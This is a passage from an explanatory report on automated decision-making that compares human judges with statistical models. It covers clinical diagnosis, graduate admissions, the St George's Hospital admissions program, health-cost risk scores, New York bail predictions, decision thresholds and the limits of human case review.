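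The average clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated .31. The best clinician reached .39 and the best model .43. Of the models, 86% were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Goldberg also fitted models to part of the profiles and tested them on the rest, to check that they worked on new cases. When fitted to only a tenth of the profiles, 72% of the models still did better than their clinicians.

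The gain is real but small, and a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves could reach .46. Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient gave .35, which was better than modelling a typical clinician. A model of that average scored slightly less, .33. According to the lens equation, this is because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, raising Rs from .77 to .89, so modelling the average could add little and still lost whatever C contributed. Averaging requires every clinician to rate every case, so Goldberg suggested modelling the average where clinicians' time is scarce.

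Goldberg found that a clinician's consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and that without the diagnoses there was no dependable way to identify the best judge. This should worry an agency that intends to copy its most consistent assessor, who may not be its most accurate.

### Graduate admissions and the value of the weights

Goldberg's colleague Robyn Dawes applied the same idea to his own department, psychology at the University of Oregon. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes 111 students whom the department admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, and those of a model of the committee correlated .25. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because its rating scale had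 changed from year to year. The sample includes no rejected applicants, so it can't show how good the rejections were.

In *A case study of graduate admissions*, his first report on the study, Dawes had reported that two of the conventional measures each did better alone than the committee. He concluded that the committee had evidently tried to consider other qualities, which it could describe only vaguely and could not assess, and that this made its judgements less accurate. In lens-model terms, the committee believed that its C was high.

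Dawes saw the need for a further test of whether a model of a judge works because it keeps her expertise and removes her lapses. If the model's weights hold expertise, they should do better than weights drawn at random. He and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 random-weight models for each of five tasks, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue equal weight. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

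| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

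The models of the judges beat the judges in all five tasks. But random weights did better than the models in three of the tasks, and equal weights did best in all five. In these studies, the judges' weights therefore reflected little expertise beyond knowing which cues matter and in which direction. Dawes thought experts are good at knowing this but poor at adding the cues up.

This limits how far the encoding view applies to a model of this kind. The home-care model does store the assessors' decisions, but the five hours for living alone may not reflect a considered judgement about how much that matters. The assessors' main contribution may have been to record that a person lived alone.

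Dawes knew of one published exception, from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right for 74% of the firms and the models of them for 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Goldberg then reanalysed the data. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their officers. The result therefore depended on how the analyst prepared the data. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was more accurate than either the officers or the models, at 80%.

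### How general the advantage is

These early studies used a handful of tasks, many with students as judges. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers from five decades, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. Average accuracy was .55 for the judges and .64 for the models. Average consistency was .80, and C averaged only .05.

Most of the tasks came from laboratories, which probably makes the models look better than they are. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero where an experiment did not report it. They also calculated the models' accuracy from the equation rather than testing each model on new cases, which they acknowledge is the only real test. C was .03 for novices but .17 for experts. It was also higher when judges gathered the information themselves (.13) than when the experimenter supplied it (.03), presumably because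 people who gather their own information notice things that researchers don't measure. Both differences are relevant to home-care assessors, who are experienced and gather their own information.

Putting the average values for each group into the lens equation gives a rough estimate of accuracy. For novices, it is about .54 for the person and .67 for the model. For experts, the two are nearly equal, at about .48 for the person and .50 for the model.

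A later analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found similar results after leaving out studies where judges could learn from feedback. It covered 52 tasks from 35 studies. ("Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with a model of that judge.) Models did better than judges in 42 tasks, by .07 on average, with an advantage of .12 over novices and .03 over experts. The figure for experts is compatible with no advantage, and Kaufmann and Wittmann do not think it is clearly established that the advantage differs between novices and experts. The models gained nothing in four weather-forecasting tasks, and forty general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant did slightly better than their models.

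An office that relies on hurried or inexperienced staff can therefore expect a model of their decisions to improve accuracy. An office with skilled assessors who visit people at home should expect little or no improvement, though a model may still save it money. Goldberg pointed out that experts can do other work once the model exists, so they would have to be substantially more accurate than their models to justify the cost of keeping them on the task.

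All of this evidence also depends on having an outcome against which to check both the person and the model, as does the research on bail, where economists have compared judges with a model of the judges. Hours of home care have no such outcome, so the agency can't calculate r, G, Re or C. It can calculate only Rs, which measures how closely the model follows the assessors. An agency that reports 90% agreement with its staff has shown that it copied them well, but not that they were right. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, that if all the judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, the model will repeat it. Averaging doesn't correct a shared misconception either.

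### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-known case of such copying comes from St George's, a London medical school. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes what happened. St George's received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and to remove inconsistencies between the staff who chose. He analysed how they made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all of the initial selection.

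The program used information from the national application form to calculate a score that decided who got an interview. The form did not ask about race, so the program derived it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

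Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. Its close agreement with the panel supports this. To copy these selectors accurately, the program had to mark down women and minorities. Without that penalty, it would presumably have matched the panel less well and so looked like a worse program. But the program also made the bias consistent, because from 1982 it applied that penalty in the same way to every form. Solove and Matsumi consider consistent bias more damaging than the uneven prejudices of individuals.

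The program also made the discrimination possible to prove. People had long suspected medical schools of it, but a selector who turns down a woman can always point to something else in her application. Figures for the student body made St George's look better than Westminster, another London school, because 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster. These percentages meant little because nobody collected the same figures for applicants. A program is easier to examine. One that discriminates has to contain a definite instruction to lower a score for a woman or for a certain kind of surname, and anyone can run the same application through it twice with only the name changed. A panel can't be tested this way because its members would remember the first application.

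Even so, the instruction stayed in the program for years before anyone outside the school heard of it. Many of the staff involved in selection did not know what the program contained, and the commission criticised those who did for failing to report the bias. It recommended that everyone who takes part in selection by computer should have a duty to find out what is in the program, and that no one should have sole charge of any stage. It also wanted the application form to ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who applied. The school cooperated with the inquiry and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

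### Essay scoring

Franglen set out to match the panel and could say which facts his program used. Newer methods find their own patterns in thousands of examples. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses automated essay marking to show how the resulting models can be both "too much like" human decision-makers and too different from them.

If a school trains a model on several thousand essays and the grades teachers gave them, the model may well smooth out differences between strict and lenient markers, which is the advantage Goldberg found. It also learns anything the markers had in common. If they tended to mark down essays written in a regional dialect, the model will do so too, and pupils may be less likely to complain because a computer's grade looks objective.

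A model may reach the same grades as teachers by a different method. For example, it might give higher marks to essays with sophisticated vocabulary. This can reproduce teachers' grades reasonably well, since people who write well tend to use more such words, but it doesn't test whether an essay is logically coherent or factually correct. The chapter takes this example from Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring. A teacher will notice if a fluent essay puts the French Revolution in the wrong century, but counting long words will not detect the error. High average agreement with teachers' grades does not reveal the problem, because essays that are fluent but wrong are rare in the training sample.

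They may become more common once pupils know or guess what raises the score. Pupils can then use longer words without improving the argument, which weakens the connection between vocabulary and quality that the model relied on. The same could happen with the home-care model if applicants learnt that living alone added five hours of care. A human assessor can also be misled, but she can ask about signs that someone else lives there, such as a coat in the hall.

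A useful test of an imitation model should therefore include cases where the shortcut and the quality it stands for differ, such as an eloquent essay full of mistakes and a plain one that is correct. The figure a school is most likely to have is the model's agreement with human graders on a random sample of ordinary essays, which will contain few cases of either kind.

### Language models as assessors

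An organisation can now use a language model to get a score without having any past decisions of its own. A language model is software that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next words, and developers usually then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. A school can give it an essay and a marking guide and ask for a grade, and an agency can give it a home-care file and a handbook and ask for a number of hours of care.

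The result still depends on human judgements, but they come from scattered sources. People who wrote reviews, school reports and complaints about benefit claimants produced some of the training text, and few of them expected to influence a decision about home care. The people who rated the model's answers, and the developer's staff who wrote the raters' instructions, affected the kind of answer it gives. Someone at the agency wrote the request, and changing its wording may change the score.

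At St George's, an investigator could compare the program with the panel it copied, but a language model has no such panel. If it gives fewer hours to applicants with foreign surnames, the pattern may come from the text, the raters, the request or some combination of them, and the agency has no file of earlier decisions to check. The developer has the text and the ratings but would also struggle to identify the source, because training adjusts the same very large set of numerical weights in response to every example. The encoding view still holds in a loose sense, since people produced everything the model learned from, but, as with a coding mistake, the applicant has nobody to ask for reasons.

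The agency can still find out what the language model does, even if it can't find out why. Goldberg's method works on any judge that produces scores. The agency can have the language model score several hundred files, then fit a regression to the results to see how much living alone affects the score. It can also submit the same file under two surnames to see whether the score changes. If its own assessors score some of the files, it can measure how closely they agree with the language model, though agreement is no better evidence of sound judgement here than it was at St George's.

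The agency also can't assume that a language model will have the consistency that made the older models attractive. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same file can receive a different score each time, and small differences in how an assessor phrases her notes may also change the score. The agency could average several runs, much as Goldberg averaged his clinicians' judgements. But repeated runs of one language model will tend to make the same mistake, whereas some of the mistakes made by Goldberg's 29 clinicians cancelled out because they were different people.

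## Models trained to predict outcomes

A model trained on outcomes learns from what later happened to people, so it can avoid a misconception that every assessor holds. A model that copies assessors can at best apply their beliefs more consistently than they did. In Goldberg's data, a formula fitted to the patients' diagnoses was far more accurate than models of individual clinicians were on average.

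The case that automated systems replace human judgement is strongest for models trained to predict outcomes. But people still choose the target, the inputs and the threshold, and their earlier decisions affect which outcomes are recorded.

### Choosing the target

Organisations usually have several aims, but a model needs a single quantity to predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of college admissions. An admissions committee can argue about how much an applicant's achievements, character and hardships should count. If the college instead trains a model to predict applicants' college grades, most of that argument ends once the committee has chosen the target, because training the model determines how much everything else counts. Ranking applicants by predicted grades would favour those who take easy classes and ignore what they might add to the college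 outside the classroom. The college could combine several aims in one target, but such combinations quickly become unwieldy and rarely get much debate.

Many organisations choose a target because they already have data on it. Police forces have records of arrests but no record of all crimes, so a model meant to predict crime may instead predict arrests, which also depend on what officers see and whom they choose to arrest.

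The best-documented example of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, which predicted the cost of a patient's care from the previous year's insurance claims. A large academic hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

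Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients for 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would be 46.5% without the disparity.

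Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic illnesses, 58% more than the White patients' average of 1.20. Their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient appointments. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one, so a model that predicted spending ranked the Black patient lower. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that even equal spending did not mean equal need, because more of the money spent on Black patients went on things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

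The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, according to slides that SCAN Health Plan published on the study, so a hospital that checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have found nothing wrong. The bias came from the decision to treat cost as a measure of need, and someone could have made that decision without thinking about race.

A research summary by NIHCM, an American health-care foundation, reports that racial bias fell significantly when the model's target included health status as well as spending. The 46.5% figure instead describes a programme in which equally ill patients have an equal chance of help. A model with a better target might still fall short of that.

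Later writers have asked whether choosing cost as the target was a mistake. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system may have wanted to cut its costs, regardless of whose health improved. In that case the target matched the goal, and the objection is to the goal. Nobody can tell from the scores which goal the health system had. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest a way to document the answer. Before building a model, its developers would work through questions about whether the target and the data suit the purpose, and record their reasoning.

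### Outcomes that earlier decisions hid

A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it lends to them. An employer learns how well someone works only if it hires them, and a court learns whether a defendant will return only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" are the recorded outcomes a model learns from. The people whose outcomes are missing are not a random sample, because earlier decision-makers chose to refuse or detain them.

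When Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York judges with a model in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), they had to deal with the problem that outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges release. Their working paper illustrates this with an invented case. Suppose judges know that a gang tattoo is a strong sign of risk and jail every young defendant they see with one, but the court's records don't mention tattoos. Every young defendant with a known outcome then has no tattoo, so a model trained on these outcomes will treat all young defendants as if they were as safe as those released. If a court used the model to release more young people, the results would be worse than the records suggested.

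Kleinberg and colleagues add that the psychologists who compared clinicians with formulas largely ignored this problem, so it is hard to know how robust their evidence is. This somewhat weakens Meehl's case for replacing human judgement, at least for decisions such as hiring or admissions, where researchers could follow up only the people an organisation had accepted.

A related difficulty in home care is that the care itself may have changed the outcome, even though hospital records show the agency whether each applicant was admitted. Suppose assessors used to give twenty hours to almost everyone who, like the 81-year-old woman, lived alone and needed full help with washing and dressing, and 8% of these people went into hospital within a year. A model trained on these records predicts an 8% chance of admission for such people, but that is their chance with twenty hours of care. Without any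 care it might be 30%. The agency then refuses the woman care because similar people who received it had a low admission rate. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a similar observation from criminology, that if judges send young offenders to a programme that works, the records may show little connection between youth and reoffending.

### Judges and defendants in New York

Soon after an arrest, a judge in New York City decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. At the time of the study, state law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. In the headline results for New York, "crime" mostly means missing a court date.

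Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) started with every arrest in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and kept the 758,027 cases in which a judge had decided about release. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, trained a model on most of the others and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

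Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. The judges might have misjudged the risk, or they might have known it and thought it didn't justify jail. If they knew the risk, we would expect a stricter judge to jail the same people as a lenient one, plus the next riskiest.

In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so within one courthouse and month lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to compare a model's choices of whom to jail with those of stricter judges. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers knew the outcomes of the defendants released by the most lenient judges, so they started with that group and had the model pick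 additional people to jail until it matched the stricter judges' jailing rate. They then counted the missed court dates among those who remained free. Because this comparison only removes people from the released group, it doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

They repeated the exercise with a second model, trained to predict whether a judge would release the defendant. It is the same kind of model as Goldberg's models of his clinicians, and it never uses the defendants' later behaviour.

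| Who chooses the additional 6.6 points of defendants to jail | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|
| The stricter judges themselves | 9.9% |
| The model of judges' decisions | 13.4% |
| The model of defendants' outcomes | 20.1% |

Consistently copying the judges accounted for about a third of the improvement in this group, and roughly half over the whole range of strictness. Learning from outcomes accounted for the rest. The model of judges' decisions draws on many judges, so it might have gained from averaging out their differences. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues built a separate model for each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these also did better than the actual judges. They conclude that what judges notice in the courtroom but the records omit, such as a defendant's demeanour, makes their predictions worse on balance. In lens model terms, the judges' C was too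 small to make up for their inconsistency.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if a court followed the model in every case. This would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they assumed these people would have the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, they estimated in the published study that following the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by 41.9% with no more missed dates. The assumption fails if judges had good reasons for jailing people that aren't in the records. They therefore also tested the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. About 58% of the reduction in missed dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained.

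The evidence that judges mispredict is therefore strong, but the exact size of the gain is much less certain. The estimate comes from a simulation in which judges always follow the model, whereas real judges often override risk scores. A replication with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties found smaller gains, either 18.8% less crime (here including new arrests) or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

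The judges may also have been weighing things other than risk. A judge may release a mother of small children knowing that she might miss a hearing, and Kleinberg and colleagues would count this as a misprediction. They had no data on family or employment. They cite indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges moved their decisions towards the risk-based guidelines they were given. They argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. But a judge might also follow a guideline because it looks official, so this is weak support.

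The results for other targets are more convincing. The model trained on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those arrests would have reduced them by 57.3% and still done better than the judges on missed dates. So judges who cared more about violence than about attendance were also falling short of that aim. Both models had the same defendants and inputs, so the gap between the two reductions shows how much the choice of target matters.

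Later research has made the claim about judges more precise and improved the methods. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, stress that predicting flight is hard even for experienced judges because people reason badly about probabilities. In a separate paper, reported by Courthouse News, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about risk. This is a minimum, so we can't infer from it how well the other judges predict. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes estimates under selective labels more statistically rigorous. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to measure whether judges' overrides improve accuracy.

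### Choosing the inputs

Kleinberg and colleagues did not give their model the defendants' race or ethnicity. Other facts about a defendant can indicate race or ethnicity, so leaving race out doesn't guarantee any particular result. With the same number of people in jail, the share of those jailed who were Black or Hispanic would have been slightly higher under the model (90.1%) than under the judges (88.9%).

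They then ranked defendants separately within each racial group and capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the number the judges had jailed. This preserved almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Stricter limits lowered the minority share of the jail population below its level under the judges and still reduced missed dates. But to apply such a limit, a court must use race in its decisions, even though the model did not use race in its predictions. Data on court attendance cannot determine whether that is fairer than ignoring race altogether, which is a question of policy and law.

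An input may also predict the outcome well and still be a bad reason for a decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes research by Barbara Kiviat on car insurance in the United States. Many states limit insurers' use of events such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereavement can cause money troubles, and someone short of money may be more likely to claim for a minor accident, but legislators thought it wrong to charge people more for a misfortune they had not caused.

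Someone also has to decide how much information is worth collecting. An insurer that knows only the model and colour of a car will charge a careful driver of a red sports car as if she drove like other owners of that car. A device that records her driving would give a better prediction but reduce her privacy. The chapter notes that the insurer usually weighs this trade-off from its own point of view, although the driver might weigh it differently. The home-care agency makes a similar choice when it leaves a box off the assessor's form.

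### The threshold

A model gives a probability, and the agency needs a yes or a no. Suppose the agency can either grant or refuse care, and p is the predicted chance that an applicant will enter hospital. If it grants care, it makes a mistake when the applicant would have stayed out of hospital anyway, which has a chance of 1 − p. If it refuses, it makes a mistake when the applicant goes into hospital, which has a chance of p. Write Cg for the cost of a wrongful grant and Cr for the cost of a wrongful refusal. Then:

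```
expected cost of granting = (1 − p) × Cg
expected cost of refusing = p × Cr

The two are equal when (1 − p*) × Cg = p* × Cr, so

p* = Cg / (Cg + Cr)
```

The agency should grant care whenever p is above the threshold p*. If its managers think a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful grant, then Cr = 4 × Cg and p* = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Once a programmer has entered 0.2 in the software, nobody can tell from the number alone that it came from the managers' opinion about the two mistakes.

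The formula also gives the relative weight of the two errors that a threshold implies. The agency's threshold of 10% for the smaller package implies that a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, whether or not anyone there thought so. The woman of 81, whose predicted chance is 8%, would get care only if the managers considered a wrongful refusal at least 11.5 times as bad. The calculation also depends on the choice of target. A refusal counts as wrongful only if she then goes into hospital, so it would count as correct even if she stayed at home unwashed for a year.

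Judges also have thresholds, though unwritten ones. Kleinberg and colleagues inferred them from the predicted risk of the additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed. Their estimates range from a 39.7% chance of missing court for the second most lenient fifth of judges to 30.7% for the strictest fifth. They call these estimates somewhat arbitrary and probably too low. In the formula, release is the grant and p is the chance that the defendant returns to court. If the judges assessed risk as the model did, the formula implies that the second most lenient fifth treated a missed court date as at most about 1.5 times as bad as jailing someone who would have returned, and the strictest fifth treated it as at most about 2.3 times as bad.

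Kleinberg and colleagues call the choice of threshold a normative matter, and they simulate the consequences of several thresholds, assuming judges always follow the system's warnings. Warning judges about any defendant whose predicted risk was above 39.7% would have increased jailing by 2.9 percentage points and reduced missed court dates by 11.8%. With the same predictions but a threshold of 30.7%, jailing would have increased by 6.7 points and missed court dates would have fallen by 23.4%. The lower threshold would have led to 3,800 more people being jailed for every 100,000 defendants.

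Many organisations set a threshold by what they can afford. The hospital that used the cost model put forward the top 3% of patients, whatever their level of need. Whoever sets the budget therefore decides how bad a refusal has to be before it counts, and may never have seen the budget as a judgement about individual patients. The formula also assumes that each kind of mistake does the same harm to everyone. One defendant may lose her job and home after two months in jail while another loses much less, and a single threshold doesn't account for that difference.

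### The dispute over predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to this whole class of systems. Two of them, Barocas and Narayanan, also wrote the textbook chapter that uses the term "predictive optimization". For the paper, the team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, identified 47 systems in use and examined eight of the most consequential. They tested these eight against seven criticisms from earlier research and concluded that the same flaws recur, are hard to fix by technical means and cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. In a 2022 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". They want developers to have to show how a system avoids the flaws before anyone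 accepts it as legitimate.

One of their main criticisms is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. In the health-cost study, the care programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most, so choosing them required estimating how much it would help each person. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid this difficult task by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. A better measure of sickness removes much of the racial bias but doesn't test that assumption. The home-care agency's model likewise predicts hospital admissions without testing whether the patients most likely to be admitted would benefit most from help. The four critics have since written *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) with a larger group of researchers.

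The criticism has less force against the bail study. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because a defendant in jail can't flee, so the only unknown is what the defendant would do if released. They also say it would be foolish to infer from a good prediction of reoffending that a model could improve on judges' sentences, since sentences also depend on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody has measured. Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction, but by their standard many of the systems that Wang and colleagues criticise would need far more evidence than their developers have offered.

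The two sides also disagree about how accurate a model must be. The bail model scored .707 on a common measure, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to one who attended. Guessing would score .5. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* says typical models score between .7 and .8, and asks whether that is accurate enough to justify separating a child from its parents. The family would take little comfort from hearing that no better prediction was possible. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that such a score can't show whether a model should be used, because that depends on how well judges already decide. Even a poor model would help if judges released people at random, and an excellent one would not help if they already ranked defendants perfectly. This is the better argument for bail, because the court has to decide about every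 defendant with or without a model. It is weaker where an organisation takes on a new power because software has made prediction easy, since there are no earlier decisions to improve on.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, have also defended such models with Cass Sunstein. They argue that a model's builders must make explicit choices of target and weight, and that outsiders can examine these choices more easily than a person's reasons. Barocas accepts part of this. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes his paper with Rediet Abebe, Kleinberg and others, which states that computing "requires explicit choices about inputs, objectives, constraints, and assumptions". The chapter adds that this may be good if it brings policy questions into the open.

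The health-cost study, which Mullainathan also co-wrote, is good evidence for the argument. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to a single choice because the model had a single target, which they could compare with other measures of health. No one could have done this with several hundred doctors who each referred the patients they thought most in need. Similarly, researchers needed five years of records and an elaborate statistical design to infer the thresholds New York's judges used, which a model's builders would have had to write down.

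But people can examine an explicit choice only if they can see it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that most large systems are proprietary and researchers usually have to study them from outside. Obermeyer's team had unusual access to this one through a hospital. The patients it ranked too low had no such access and no reason to suspect a problem, and the software was already in use across the country. The weights are also less explicit than the target. Nobody chose them one by one, and a sum of many decision trees doesn't give a defendant a reason she could dispute, although a researcher can test how it responds to different cases.

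Both arguments are therefore partly right. Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of proof on the developer, and for systems that decide who gets help, few developers could meet it just by showing that their model predicts accurately. But the presumption against these models is unfair if the existing system doesn't have to meet the same test. The New York judges jailed many low-risk people while releasing others who were far more likely to miss court, and a low-risk defendant who spent two months in jail had a legitimate complaint against that system too. Kleinberg and his co-authors show in their reply that a model can be easier to scrutinise than a judge, but their argument doesn't oblige anyone to publish what the model is trained to predict, or to discuss that choice with the people affected before training begins.

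The home-care agency could at least find out whether its target makes sense. If it assigns assessors to visits by rota, as the courts assign judges, generous and strict assessors will see similar applicants. The agency can then compare how many of each group's clients later went into hospital to estimate what the extra hours achieved. It could do the same for falls, or for how clients and their relatives are coping, if it began to record them.

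## Whether people reviewing single cases catch errors

Organisations that run automated decision systems commonly answer critics by saying that a person checks the results. In this kind of check, called a case review, someone examines a single automated decision before or after it takes effect. Reviewers can correct the system's mistakes, but they can also overturn decisions that were right, so review helps only if they correct more decisions than they get wrong by overturning them.

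### Which errors a reviewer can see

An official who approves decisions before they take effect sees every case, so she can find wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals and stop a mistake before it harms anyone. But most of the decisions she checks will be correct, and she often has only the facts that the system had. An official who checked the Arkansas amputee's form would have read that the applicant had no foot problems and found nothing wrong with the result.

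On appeal, a reviewer sees only the cases of people who object. Hardly anyone appeals against getting too much care, so wrongful grants stay hidden, as do many wrongful refusals. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom have neither the means nor the knowledge to use it. The remedy may also come too late. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, Indiana's automated system cut off a cancer patient, Omega Young, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. But appeals do let applicants supply facts the system never had.

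In some organisations, staff review only the cases that the system flags, for example because a score falls near the threshold or a field is blank. The home-care model might flag the 81-year-old woman, since her predicted 8% chance of admission is close to the 10% needed for care. If a clerk attached someone else's hospital records to a man's file and his predicted chance came out at 1% as a result, the model would not flag him. Flagging saves staff time, but no one checks unflagged cases like his, where the score is wrong but far from the threshold.

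All of these reviewers look at one file at a time, so they cannot see errors that appear only across many files. A selector at St George's who checked a single rejected application could not have told from it that the program marked down women.

### The break-even condition

Three figures determine whether review reduces the number of errors. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, s the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f the share of right decisions that reviewers wrongly override. For N cases:

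```
errors corrected = s × e × N
errors created   = f × (1 − e) × N

Review reduces errors only if s × e > f × (1 − e)
```

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of the wrong decisions and override 5% of the right ones.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees | 9,025 | 300 |
| Reviewer overrides | 475 | 200 |

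The reviewers correct 200 errors but create 475, so the total rises from 500 to 775. They aren't obviously careless, since they leave 95% of the right decisions alone, but there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one. Review therefore reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one, and these reviewers are only eight times as likely. To reduce errors, they would have to override fewer than about 2.1% of the right decisions while catching the same share of wrong ones, or catch more than 95% of the wrong ones while still overriding 5% of the right ones.

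The same reviewers would correct more errors than they introduced if they reviewed appeals. People who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal, so the error rate e is higher among appeals. Suppose 600 people appeal and the system wrongly refused 120 of them, making e 20%. The reviewers would correct 48 wrong refusals and reverse 24 right ones. When a system is wrong very often, almost any review helps. The Contrarian reports that an audit of Michigan's unemployment system found 93% of its fraud flags to be wrong. At that rate, an official who cancelled accusations at random would have removed many more errors than she created.

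The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but an organisation may not. If its managers think a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful grant, and the reviewers corrected 200 wrongful refusals while creating 475 wrongful grants, the review was worth having, because 4 × 200 is more than 475. The condition also assumes only two possible outcomes, but an assessor who rightly rejects the model's figure of ten hours may still choose the wrong number herself.

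### Green's survey of oversight policies

Few governments have asked for these figures before relying on review. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a nominal human step. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green found no policy that requires an agency to test, before it adopts a system, whether people can oversee it.

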